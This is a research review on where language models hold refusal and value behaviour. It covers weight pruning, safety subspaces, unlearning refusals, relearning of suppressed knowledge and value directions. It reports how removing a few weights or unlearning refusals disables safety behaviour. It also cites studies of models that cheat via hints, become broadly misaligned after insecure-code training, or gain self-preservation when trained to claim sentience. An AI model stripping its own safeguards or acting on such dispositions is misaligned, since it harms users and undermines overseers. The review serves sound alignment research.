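Several defenses against harmful fine-tuning assume that a model keeps its safety training in identifiable weights or directions, which developers could then protect. The best evidence for such a region comes from Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They studied two chat versions of Llama 2 and scored each weight's importance for refusing harmful requests:

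importance = average of |W_ij × ∂L/∂W_ij|

Here L is the loss on examples of refusals. The product estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. A weight of 0.5 with a slope of 0.2 scores 0.1. Wei and colleagues also scored the weights on ordinary instructions, which they call utility, and kept only those that ranked high for safety but not for utility.

About 3% of the weights remained. Removing them raised the share of harmful requests the models failed to refuse from zero to over 90%, while average accuracy on six ordinary tests stayed largely intact. A version of the method that looked for directions instead of individual weights isolated about 2.5% of the directions, with similar results.

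This is a single dissociation, so refusal may be more fragile than the abilities those six tests measure. Wei and colleagues also counted an attack as successful if the reply lacked typical refusal phrases. Some of the weights may therefore support a habit of opening with "I am sorry" rather than a judgment about harm.

Freezing the weights preserved the refusals only when further fine-tuning was slight. Wei and colleagues suggest that stronger fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original mechanism.

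### Projecting updates onto safety directions

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested candidate safety subspaces in five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version, and used singular value decomposition to find the directions in which each weight matrix had changed most. The top k directions formed the supposed safety subspace. The researchers also built one from models they had fine-tuned only on safe responses.

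Next, they fine-tuned the aligned models on mathematics, on harmful answers, or on a mixture of the two, and split each new weight change Δ into a part inside the subspace and a part outside it. If U_k holds the k directions as columns, the part inside is

P_kΔ = U_kU_kᵀΔ

An update's "energy" is the share of its squared length that lies inside the subspace. If Δ is (3, 4) and the subspace is the first axis, the part inside is (3, 0), so the energy is 9/25, or 36%. The energy grew steadily with k and was about the same for the harmful and mathematical updates, although a safety subspace should capture more of the harmful one. It was also about the same for two control subspaces, one built from randomly chosen directions in the alignment update and the other from directions in a random matrix.

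The top directions affected behavior more than random directions with the same energy. The table shows results for models trained on a mix of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, when half of the directions were kept. Harmfulness is a judge's score from 1 to 5.

| Model | Measure | Before training | Random half kept | Top half kept | Whole update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Mathematics | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
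| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Harmfulness | 1.55 | 1.68 | 1.80 | 2.16 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | Mathematics | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | Harmfulness | 1.47 | 1.57 | 1.69 | 1.99 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | Mathematics | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | Harmfulness | 1.30 | 1.48 | 1.60 | 1.96 |

In the smallest model, the top directions carried more of both the useful and the harmful learning. Removing them lowered both mathematical ability and harmfulness. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that such directions are generally powerful and not specific to safety. The largest model fits this conclusion less well, because its top directions increased harmfulness more than random ones did but gave no extra gain in mathematics. The differences are small enough that this could be noise.

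Perhaps a safety subspace exists somewhere other than in the top directions of the alignment update. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore compared the dominant subspaces of the different updates directly. Their overlap measure extends the one Nadaf used to subspaces with different numbers of dimensions:

overlap = ‖Q_VᵀQ_W‖² / min(k_V, k_W)

Q_V and Q_W each hold perpendicular unit vectors that span one of the two subspaces, which have dimensions k_V and k_W. The overlap is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other. For random subspaces of a d-dimensional space, it averages max(k_V, k_W)/d.

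All the pairs of updates overlapped more than chance would predict, and the harmful and mathematical updates overlapped most. If safety had its own subspace, the largest overlap should have been between the harmful and alignment updates, because both would have changed that subspace, in opposite directions. The harmful and mathematical updates start from the same aligned model, which might make them alike for reasons unrelated to safety. That cannot be the whole explanation, because in the models fine-tuned only on safe responses, the mathematical update overlapped most with the safety update.

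The results for activations were similar. Activations from harmful and harmless prompts varied most within overlapping subspaces, and the subspaces for two sets of harmful prompts did not always overlap more with each other than with those for harmless prompts. This comparison could easily miss a small safety signal, because the directions along which activations vary most need not be the ones that control behavior.

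### Do the two results conflict?

Wei and colleagues searched for weights that matter for refusals and then discarded those that also matter for ordinary instructions, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues took the largest changes made by alignment or safety training without removing directions that other abilities use. The results from Ponkshe and colleagues are strong evidence against using those directions as a defense, but they do not rule out a smaller subspace chosen to avoid general abilities. Their conclusion that safety is not linearly separable therefore goes further than their tests support.

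The interventions also differ, since removing weights from a finished model shows what its current refusals depend on, while projecting a fine-tuning update shows which directions carry new learning. Wei and colleagues' freezing experiment suggests that a model can depend on a few weights to refuse while later training overrides the refusals through many others. The same difference between where a behavior can be disabled and where training changes it appeared in Nadaf's experiments and in the work on editing facts.

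The more serious challenge to Wei and colleagues is whether their method finds the same weights when the safety dataset changes. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) applied it and three other methods to ten safety datasets each. They measured agreement by dividing the number of weights found with all ten datasets by the number found with at least one. With the importance score described above, agreement was 0.28–0.46, depending on the model and settings. It fell to 0.15–0.26 after they removed the weights that also mattered for ordinary instructions. For a method that looks for whole neurons, agreement fell from 0.48–0.62 to 0.14–0.19. They also could not reproduce the safety layers reported in earlier work.

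They read this as a failure to find a stable safety region, but requiring agreement across all ten datasets is strict. In one Llama 2 model, where each region was the top 1% of weights, the overlap score was 0.29. For ten regions of equal size, that means between 29% and 80% of each region is common to all of them. Ten random selections of 1% would share almost no weights. Some of the agreement is unrelated to safety, because the importance score multiplies each slope by the weight itself, so large weights tend to rank high on any dataset. Removing the weights used for ordinary instructions should reduce this effect, and in that Llama 2 model the overlap score then fell to 0.18. The evidence fits a partly stable core of weights for refusals, with the rest of the region depending on the examples used to find it.

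"Safety" in these experiments mostly means refusing harmful requests. Wei and colleagues tested refusals and ordinary abilities, and Ponkshe and colleagues tested harmful answers and mathematics. To learn whether the 3% of weights store anything broader than refusal, researchers would have to remove them and measure deception, flattery and the treatment of different groups of people. They would also have to compare the results with those from removing random weights that damage general ability equally. If only refusals changed, the region would be better described as a refusal mechanism than as the place where the model's values are stored.

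## What do the side effects of unlearning reveal?

Unlearning is training meant to remove one piece of knowledge or one behavior without changing the rest of the model. Measuring what else changes gives one row of an interference matrix. Unlearning is especially useful for studying refusals, because researchers can stop a model from refusing in one area without showing it any harmful answers. Experiments on emergent misalignment have mostly trained models on harmful answers, which may also teach the model what sort of character gives such answers.

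### Unlearning objectives

Researchers put the examples they want to remove in a forget set and the examples they want to preserve in a retain set. Ideally, the unlearned model would behave as if it had never been trained on the forget set. Retraining a large model from scratch costs too much, so most methods fine-tune the existing one.

The simplest method, gradient ascent, raises the loss on the forget set instead of lowering it. That loss has no upper limit, so training keeps pushing after the model has stopped giving the unwanted answers, and the model soon writes gibberish. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call this catastrophic collapse and propose a loss whose pressure fades:

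L_NPO = (2/β) × average over the forget set of log(1 + r^β), where r = π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, π_ref(y | x) is the same probability before unlearning, and β is a positive constant. This is the DPO loss with the preferred response left out. Its gradient on each example equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

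W = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start r is 1, so W is 1. With β = 1, W falls to 0.18 when the answer is a tenth as likely as it was at the start, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. As β approaches zero, the method approaches gradient ascent.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes an answer less likely without specifying a replacement. Many methods therefore add a retain loss, the average of −log π_θ(y | x) over a retain set of prompts and answers, which keeps those answers likely. In tests on facts about fictional authors, Zhang and colleagues found that raising the weight of this loss from 0 to 2 improved both forgetting and general ability. They suggest that the retained examples preserve the form of an answer, so NPO removes only the facts. A retain set also hides interference, because it protects only the behaviors it contains.

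### An interference matrix for refusals

In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) collected two models' refusals of harmful prompts and used them as the forget set. For Mistral-7B, the cybersecurity set contained 620 refusals, and the safety set came from 637 prompts about physical danger. The researchers trained a LoRA adapter on each set with NPO and no retain set, then measured how often the model refused prompts in seven areas. The table shows the refusal rates for six of these areas, in percent, and the score on the MMLU knowledge test.

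| Mistral-7B | Cybersecurity | Safety | Bias | Toxicity | Medical and legal | Privacy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67 | 94 | 96.5 | 100 | 46 | 28 | 59–60 |
| Cybersecurity refusals unlearned | 6 | 64 | 94.5 | 99 | 40 | 28 | 59 |
| Safety refusals unlearned | 10 | 37 | 39.5 | 96.5 | 17 | 9.5 | 58 |

Unlike the other columns, the bias and toxicity columns give the share of answers that were free of bias or toxicity. This is because a judge looking for refusals can miss answers like "there is no way to tell", which is often a good answer to a loaded question.

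General damage is unlikely to explain the large drops, since MMLU scores hardly changed. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers kept only checkpoints whose scores on five MMLU subjects had fallen by less than 3%. *PreUnlearn* (2026) also cites evidence that fixed benchmarks such as MMLU can miss knowledge lost in unlearning.

Dividing each side effect by the intended change makes the two rows easier to compare. Unlearning cybersecurity refusals lowered them by 61 points and safety refusals by 30, a ratio of about 0.5. Unlearning safety refusals lowered both kinds by 57 points, a ratio of 1.0.

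### Reading the asymmetry

Refusals may form a hierarchy, in which a general decision to refuse comes first and then branches into reasons for particular kinds of refusal. Unlearning safety refusals would then weaken the general decision, while unlearning cybersecurity refusals would mostly affect one branch. Two papers provide some independent support for this structure. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals due to missing knowledge with refusals of harmful requests, and concludes that both involve a shared commitment that the model then specifies by type. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that directions for 11 categories of refusal differ in ways that prompt topics do not explain.

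The refusals of harmless prompts also fit a hierarchy. On questions that only sound dangerous, Mistral's refusal rate fell from 42% to 34.5% after unlearning safety refusals, but was 44.5% after unlearning cybersecurity refusals. So the safety run seems to have weakened refusing in general. This could also explain part of the fall in the bias column, since a model that refuses less often is more likely to pick one of two people when asked which is the extremist.

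But the two forget sets differed in more than their place in a hierarchy. The cybersecurity prompts came from one benchmark and covered a few kinds of attack, while the safety prompts came from several benchmarks. Removing a varied set of refusals may require a broader change to the model than removing refusals that resemble one another. GPT-3.5 also gave each safety prompt exactly one label, so a request to attack members of a religious group could have counted as safety even though it also concerns bias.

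Safety unlearning may also have been a stronger intervention. The intended changes were nearly equal (61 and 57 points), but the original model refused 94% of safety prompts and only 67% of cybersecurity prompts, and more consistent refusal may take more training to remove. For the other model, Qwen2.5-7B, Mushtaq and colleagues show that outputs in untargeted areas drifted further from the original as safety unlearning continued. Plotting each side effect against the intended change throughout both runs would show whether the asymmetry holds at every level of unlearning, but the refusal scores come from a single checkpoint per run.

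Percentage points exaggerate part of the asymmetry, because the same shift in a model's inclination to refuse changes a rate near 94% less than one near 67%. Log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), correct for this. On that scale, the collateral change per unit of intended change is 0.63 from cybersecurity to safety and 0.88 from safety to cybersecurity, a much smaller gap than the 0.5 and 1.0 measured in percentage points. The difference in the bias column remains large after the correction, at 0.14 for the cybersecurity run and 1.13 for the safety run, so it is better evidence that the two runs changed different things.

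The matrix is not a convincing double dissociation. Safety refusals fell to 37% when they were the target and to 64% in the other run. But cybersecurity refusals fell to 6% in one run and 10% in the other, and with 100 test prompts that four-point gap could easily be chance. Damage to a single general tendency to refuse could produce nearly the whole table if the safety run damaged it more, as with Shallice's resource artifacts.

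### A second model and a different training method

Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar pattern with a larger asymmetry. The table gives the collateral change per point of intended change, calculated from the published refusal scores.

| Refusals unlearned | Side effect on | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Safety | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Safety | Cybersecurity | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Cybersecurity | Bias | 0.03 | 0.07 |
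| Safety | Bias | 0.99 | 0.48 |

The two Qwen rows are not comparable, because the researchers trained an adapter for cybersecurity but all the weights for safety. The asymmetry in Qwen may therefore reflect the training method as much as the model. In Mistral, where both runs used adapters, ordinary fine-tuning on harmful answers gave an asymmetry in the same direction (0.32 and 0.73), so NPO is not the cause. The breadth of the data could still be the cause, because the fine-tuning runs used the same two sets of prompts.

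The researchers changed methods for Qwen because unlearning with adapters had made the usual wording of a refusal unlikely without removing the disposition to refuse. When asked whether to step in front of a truck, the adapted model wrote a short program that imported a "SafetyFirst" module and printed advice on avoiding dangerous situations. When asked about putting a fork in a wall socket, it returned a web server's "403 Forbidden" message. A researcher who counted only standard refusal phrases would have wrongly concluded that the unlearning had worked.

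### Similarity at layer 5

Mushtaq and colleagues also asked whether they could have predicted the side effects from the original model. For each area, they took the last-token activations of 200 prompts and found the main direction in which these varied. They then measured the cosine similarity between that direction and the activations of prompts from the other areas. They did this at layer 5 because earlier work suggested that the computation that determines whether a model refuses begins in the early-middle layers.

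In Mistral, the cybersecurity direction was most similar to safety prompts, and the safety direction was similar to prompts from every other area. The side effects followed the same pattern. This similarity measure can be asymmetric, unlike the overlap between two directions, because it compares one area's direction with another area's individual prompts.

This agreement is suggestive at best, because it rests on only two interventions and one chosen layer. It also doesn't distinguish a hierarchy of refusals from a broad forget set. Even without a hierarchy, a varied set of safety prompts would tend to give a direction that resembles many other prompts, and training on that set would tend to have wide side effects.

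### Repairing the damage with a retain set

The researchers then repeated the safety run with a retain set that mixed refusals from the other areas with ordinary harmless examples. In Mistral, cybersecurity refusals, which had fallen from 67% to 10%, recovered completely, to 69.5%. The bias score rose from 39.5% to 56.5%, regaining less than a third of what it had lost. Safety refusals stayed low, at 41%. Qwen regained about half of its lost cybersecurity refusals and a fifth of its lost bias score.

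The repair shows that a model can refuse in one area and comply in the other, so the joint loss was avoidable. It doesn't show that cybersecurity refusals are separate from safety refusals, because the retain set may have taught the model new refusals instead of protecting the old ones. After ordinary fine-tuning with the same kind of retain set, Mistral refused 99% of cybersecurity prompts, far more than the original model, so at least some of those refusals were new. The incomplete repair of bias doesn't show that bias and safety share machinery either, since the retain set may have had too few examples about bias.

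Restoring refusals in one area and testing the others would be more informative. If training on cybersecurity refusals alone also brought back unbiased answers, the two behaviors would probably depend on something in common. The retain set covered all the affected areas at once, so it cannot show whether they do. Researchers have run a similar test on facts.

### Damage to neighboring knowledge

When a model unlearns facts, the damage to other facts is uneven. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) measured how far each retained example was from the forget set in the model's activations, and found that unlearning damaged closer examples more. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* had small models unlearn biology, which damaged related subjects such as medicine and chemistry more than distant ones. This was partly because the retain set did not include the related subjects.

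The same experiment measured the effect of shared structure. For the same amount of forgetting, the models whose knowledge of biology was most separate from the rest lost about four times less of the knowledge they were meant to keep under two unlearning methods. Under the third, they lost 1.3 times less, which was within the margin of error. The researchers created the separation with gradient routing, which could have changed other properties of the models too.

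Unlearning one fact can damage unrelated facts that the model represents similarly. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) found that making a model unlearn that the capital of France is Paris also disrupted superficially similar facts, including some that were completely unrelated. The activations for different facts were nearly alike because most of what the model represents while stating a fact is general. Damage can therefore spread between facts that share a sentence form. Two values could weaken together for the same reason if their test questions are worded alike.

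### Does forgotten knowledge come back?

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether unlearning removes facts from a model or only hides them. They had Llama 3 8B unlearn a set of facts that couldn't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They then retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Retraining could not have taught the model the tested facts, so any it got right must still have been in the weights.

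For facts from pre-training, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model achieved after the same retraining. To check that the test detects hidden knowledge known to be there, the researchers taught a model invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then had it unlearn them by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35%, although the layers trained on the birthdays were untouched, and retraining brought it back to 83%.

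In *BLUR* (2025), training on text with little relevance to the unlearned subject brought back some of the old answers, and training on closely related text brought back more. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes this recovery mainly to shared syntax. The "capital of France" result suggests a possible reason. If unlearning damages general representations of a sentence form, training on any text in that form could repair them.

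Neither outcome of a relearning test is conclusive. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) warns that retraining can itself add knowledge when the facts are related, and that recovery depends on how closely the format of the new data matches that of the unlearning data. A failure to relearn may mean only that the model has become worse at learning anything. In *Not All Change Is Damage*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained models to resist relearning by simulating it in advance. One version of their method kept the forgotten facts suppressed but left the models worse at learning new tasks than ordinary unlearning did. Another suppressed the facts about equally well and improved the learning of new tasks by an average of 3.5 points.

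Knowledge that a model acquired in fine-tuning seems easier to remove than knowledge from pre-training. When Deeb and Roger taught a model invented birthdays through ordinary fine-tuning and then unlearned them, two of their three unlearning methods kept recovery below 35%. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) similarly finds that models handling both images and text lose fine-tuned knowledge much faster than pre-trained knowledge. Many studies of dispositions train a bad behavior into a model and then remove it, so they may make removal look easier than it would be for a disposition from pre-training.

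### Suppression, removal and location

Suppose a model's tendencies to state two facts are s·k₁ and s·k₂, where k₁ and k₂ are how strongly each fact is stored and s is a control that both depend on. Suppression sets s to zero, so both facts disappear together even if the model stores them in different places. Retraining on the first fact raises s, which also brings back the second. Removal instead sets k₁ and k₂ to zero, so retraining on the first fact does not restore the second.

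Behaviors that disappear together may have been removed or only suppressed. If unlearning removed them, the side effects are evidence about where the model stored them. If it suppressed them, the side effects show what the suppressing mechanism responds to, which may be a topic, a sentence form or the opening words of a refusal. Unlearning may even create this mechanism. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes neurons that learn to hide the target knowledge during unlearning.

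Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) observed the difference directly in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*. They trained small two-layer networks to detect combinations of inputs, such as "x₆ and x₁₅ and x₁₁ and x₁₀", and could read from the weights which neurons encoded each combination. They erased one combination until the networks never detected it, then retrained the networks only on the others. They counted the erased combination as recovered if a network again detected at least 80% of its cases within 60 passes through the data. This happened in 83% of runs when they had erased the combination by subtracting a task vector, and in 46% when they had used gradient ascent.

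Both methods had left the original pattern of weights almost intact, and retraining moved the weights back along nearly the same line that erasure had. A third method trained a new network to imitate the old one on everything except the erased combination. That network encoded its knowledge differently, and retraining it on the other combinations never restored the erased one. Large language models may not behave like networks of this size, but the experiment confirms that a behavior can disappear completely from the outputs while its encoding barely changes.

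*LACUNA*, which plants details about invented people in known weights, gave a similar result in language models with one and seven billion weights. It scores an unlearning method by the probability that a weight holding the information shows more sign of editing than a weight that doesn't. The best existing method, a variant of NPO, suppressed email addresses almost as well as a method that was given the right weights. But it scored only 0.515, compared with 0.915 for the method given the right weights and 0.5 for indiscriminate editing. So the weights that unlearning changes can be almost no help in locating the knowledge.

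Precise targeting also seemed to make forgetting last. When the researchers fine-tuned the unlearned models on other people's details, the models from the informed method leaked the fewest email addresses, but no fewer phone and license numbers than those from the NPO variant. However, *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) reports a controlled experiment in which accurately locating inserted information did not predict which intervention would work better.

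### Suppressed dispositions

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, tested whether trained-in dispositions return after being suppressed, as facts do. They trained one copy of GPT-OSS-20B to cheat by following hints that pointed to wrong answers, and trained another on insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned. They then suppressed each behavior with ordinary fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, or a new form of reinforcement learning that starts the model partway through a bad answer and rewards it for recovering.

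After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples, cheating rose from 5.9% to 11.1% in the fine-tuned model and from 2.0% to 4.1% with the new method. The original model already followed such hints 26.1% of the time, so these increases do not prove that the trained-in cheating had survived. Broad misalignment barely changed after the same examples. This differs from what happened to pre-trained facts, possibly because the misalignment came from fine-tuning.

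Training on more insecure code brought the misalignment back, at very different speeds depending on how it had been reduced. Fine-tuning had lowered the rate from 29.5% to 3.8%, and ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it to 3.2%. After 18,000 more examples of insecure code, the rates rose to 14.8% and 6.3% respectively, while the new method kept the rate below 2%. The insecure code could have taught the disposition again, so we could conclude that it had been hidden only if it returned faster than it developed in a model that had never been misaligned. Still, the fine-tuned model and the one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had almost the same score before the additional training and responded differently to it, as did the models of Huang, Chen and Dong.

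## Does a model represent different kinds of value separately?

Most of the experiments described above measured harmfulness or refusal. A claim about where a model stores its values needs finer distinctions, such as between honesty and fairness, or between moral and economic value. If a model represents two kinds of value close together, training that changes one might also change the other.

### Good deeds and good grammar

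English speakers use "good" for kind acts, correct sentences and valuable objects. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether language models represent these meanings separately. They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from very immoral to very moral, then made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors, so morality and grammar vary independently across the 68 sentences. Each sentence in a second set of 68 mentions an irrelevant object, such as a cheap or expensive watch on a nurse's wrist, so that morality varies independently of price.

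People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated (0.05), but the correlation was 0.46 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.40 in Gemma 3 27B. Qwen's moral ratings closely matched people's (0.97) and hardly depended on grammar, but its grammar ratings depended on morality. On a scale from −10 to 10, it gave a grammar score of −3.77 to the grammatical sentence "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult", and 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water that contained the error "my retirement saving".

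| Model | Grammar ratings: correlation with morality | With grammar | Price ratings: correlation with morality | With price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.09 | 0.96 | −0.01 | 0.96 |
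| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

The strongest models hardly conflated the different kinds of value. This is partly because morality and grammar are nearly uncorrelated in these sentences, so the squared correlations of a model's grammar judgments with grammar and with morality can't add up to much more than 1. A model that judges grammar almost perfectly therefore has little room for a moral bias. Lack of knowledge may also explain some of the conflation, since a model that doesn't know what a wall clock costs may fall back on how pleasant the sentence is. But size alone did not predict which models conflated morality with grammar (a correlation of 0.03).

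Cho and colleagues tested another possible explanation, that models rate both bad grammar and bad deeds low because both are unusual in text. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity correlated only weakly with the moral ratings (−0.15). When they chose sentences with matched perplexity at every level of grammar, the correlation between moral and grammar ratings was still 0.40.

### Reversing the moral direction

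Cho and colleagues also looked for the conflation in the models' activations. They found a moral direction by comparing average activations on 48 descriptions of good actions and 48 of bad ones, and found directions for grammar and price similarly. At layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B, the sentences' positions along the moral and grammar directions correlated at 0.75. Morality affected positions along both directions, but grammar affected only those along the grammar direction.

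As with the asymmetry in Nadaf's results, the angle between the directions can't explain this by itself, but a difference in the strength of the two signals could. Suppose the cosine similarity is 0.3, and that moral differences between sentences shift the activations by 10 units along the moral direction, while grammatical differences shift them by 2 units along the grammar direction. Morality then adds 3 units to the grammar reading, more than the 2 units from grammar, while grammar adds only 0.6 units to a moral reading that varies by 10. Predicting interference would therefore require the strengths of the signals as well as the angle.

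The method would also need the right layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, positions along the moral and price directions had a correlation of 0.37 at layer 9 and −0.80 at layer 17, so the two values look similar at one layer and opposed at another. Overlap inside a model also may not affect its answers. In Qwen3 32B, morality affected the sentences' positions along the grammar direction but was almost uncorrelated with the model's grammar ratings.

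To test whether the moral signal causes the errors, Cho and colleagues reversed the moral component of the activation. Ordinary ablation, which subtracts the component once, did not have reliable effects, so they subtracted it twice. This replaces the activation h with h − 2(h · u)u, where u is the unit vector in the moral direction. For example, if h = (2, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), the result is (−0.4, −2.2), which has the same length as h.

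In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B, this intervention lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68. Its grammar ratings became more accurate, and the correlation between its price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 in the best layer, though the effect varied between layers. Unrelated judgments, such as the sizes of animals, did not change consistently. General damage to the model probably wouldn't improve two kinds of judgment, so this is good evidence that the moral signal was interfering with them. The improvement also shows that the overlapping values are partly separable, since intervening on one could help the model judge another.

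### One axis for many judgments

Lu, Song and Wang (2025) argued in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* that models make very different judgments along a single axis. They asked Qwen2.5-14B to support or oppose statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option", recorded its activations just before it answered, and found the direction in which the activations varied most. At layer 28, that direction explained 26.3% of their variation, and positions along it had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's decisions.

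Steering along this axis also changed whether the model judged news headlines to be positive or negative. It changed choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana". The axis applied to facts too. When the model answered questions about whether one letter comes before another in the alphabet, positions along the value axis correlated at 0.995 with positions along an axis derived from those questions.

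That number makes the two axes look more alike than they are. Lu and colleagues also compared the axes' directions in eight models. The similarity was only 0.38–0.80 between the value and alphabet axes, and 0.33–0.68 between the value axis and one for positive and negative words. Test items can have similar positions along two different directions if the items vary mainly along one line. For example, the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) have the same order and spacing along the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Cho and colleagues' correlations are more informative here because their sentences varied independently in the two qualities being compared.

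The axis may represent agreement more than value. Lu and colleagues measured it at the point where the model was about to answer "support", "positive" or "right". In smaller models, it tracked the model's answers better than it tracked the truth. Gemma-2 9B answered only 51% of the alphabet questions correctly, but positions along the axis perfectly separated its "right" answers from its "wrong" ones. Lu and colleagues describe the axis as a signal for assent and predict that it will have little effect on tasks that don't call for a verdict, such as adding two numbers.

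If they are right, an interference matrix built from agree-or-disagree questions has a serious weakness. Training that makes a model more willing to agree would shift its scores for many values at once, even if the model represents those values separately. Free-form answers should reduce the problem but may not remove it. When Lu and colleagues steered a model as it wrote about a disputed claim, both its arguments and its conclusion moved toward support or opposition.

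### A model's own values and prompted ones

Han and colleagues found more than one mechanism even for a single value. For each of ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as benevolence and power, they extracted one direction from the model's ordinary answers and another from its answers when a system prompt told it to prioritize that value. The two directions partly overlapped.

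They then removed the part of each direction that pointed along the other, and steered with what was left. The table shows the average increase in Qwen2.5-7B's expression of the target value across five languages.

| Direction | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Free answers (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own value | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Own value, with the prompted part removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
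| Prompted value | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Prompted value, with the model's own part removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

On the questionnaire, the prompted direction kept most of its effect, while the model's own direction lost most of its own. In free answers, each kept about half. The questionnaire results alone would have suggested that a model's own values are little more than a weaker version of its prompted ones.

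The extra part of the prompted directions was similar across all ten values (average cosine similarity 0.48), and steering along it made models follow instructions more closely on tasks unrelated to values. Prompting therefore seems to make a model more compliant in general, whichever value the prompt names. Han and colleagues did not fine-tune on values, but their result suggests that training a model to express a value on request could strengthen compliance more than the value itself. That would fit the finding that training on insecure code causes less broad misalignment when the user asks for the insecure code.

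Schwartz arranged the ten values in a circle, with compatible values such as benevolence and universalism close together and conflicting ones such as benevolence and achievement on opposite sides. The directions that the two mechanisms share formed a similar circle, and two dimensions explained 72.5% of the variation among them. So the model does not place these values along a single line from good to bad. This doesn't contradict Lu and colleagues, because a model could represent several values while it writes and still combine them into one judgment when it has to agree or disagree.

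Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, make a stronger claim that models represent values separately. They studied care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, which moral foundations theory treats as distinct parts of human morality. In each of seven base models, they found a direction for each foundation and tested it on human-labeled Reddit posts. All 35 directions distinguished moral posts from comparison posts, so the models had learned something about every foundation before post-training.

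Some of these distinctions were weak, though. The study reports an area under the curve above 0.55 in every case, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The effect of post-training varied. For example, it made care more distinct in Llama-3.1-8B but made all five foundations less distinct in Qwen2.5-7B. Steering along a foundation's direction usually changed the model's answers about that foundation as expected. It also shifted the model's scores on Schwartz's values and its political views, so the foundations are not independent even though their directions are distinguishable.

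### Does closeness predict interference?

Cho and colleagues suggest that emergent misalignment spreads because models already represent different kinds of harmfulness close together before fine-tuning. They found similar conflation in base models and their post-trained versions, which fits this explanation. They plan to test the connection, but their experiments so far compared morality with grammar and price, not one kind of harm with another.

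The best evidence that closeness matters comes from *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, which found that prompts closer to the harmful training data tended to get more harmful answers after training. However, this correlation was calculated on averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which hides much of the variation between individual prompts. For the medical, financial and sports datasets, though not for insecure code, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which gave the model more freedom to answer harmfully.

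Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used activations recorded before fine-tuning to predict the alignment scores of individual prompts afterwards. The activations explained 20–50% of the variation in those scores. They fitted a statistical model to the scores of some prompts and tested it on others, so the activations contained useful information, but not necessarily in the form of distance. They also note that activations before training can't be the whole explanation, because the same model gave different patterns of scores after training on different datasets.

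There is less evidence about named values. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports that fine-tuning for helpfulness reduced a model's trained-in compassion for animals to below the level of the base model, by 1.12 standard deviations, while fine-tuning on code had no significant effect. The paper suggests that helpfulness data overlaps more with compassion in the model's representations than code data does. But the two datasets also differ in many other ways.

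Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, measured interference among 24 traits, including honesty-humility, cooperation and power-seeking. They fine-tuned three models on 50 examples of each trait in turn and scored the resulting models on all the other traits. For example, training for cooperation made models more willing to help with harmful requests, and training models to claim sentience increased self-preservation.

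They then compared ways of predicting the side effects of fine-tuning:

| Prediction based on | Rank correlation with the measured side effects |
|---|---|
| The same training in the other two models | 0.71 |
| Prompting the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
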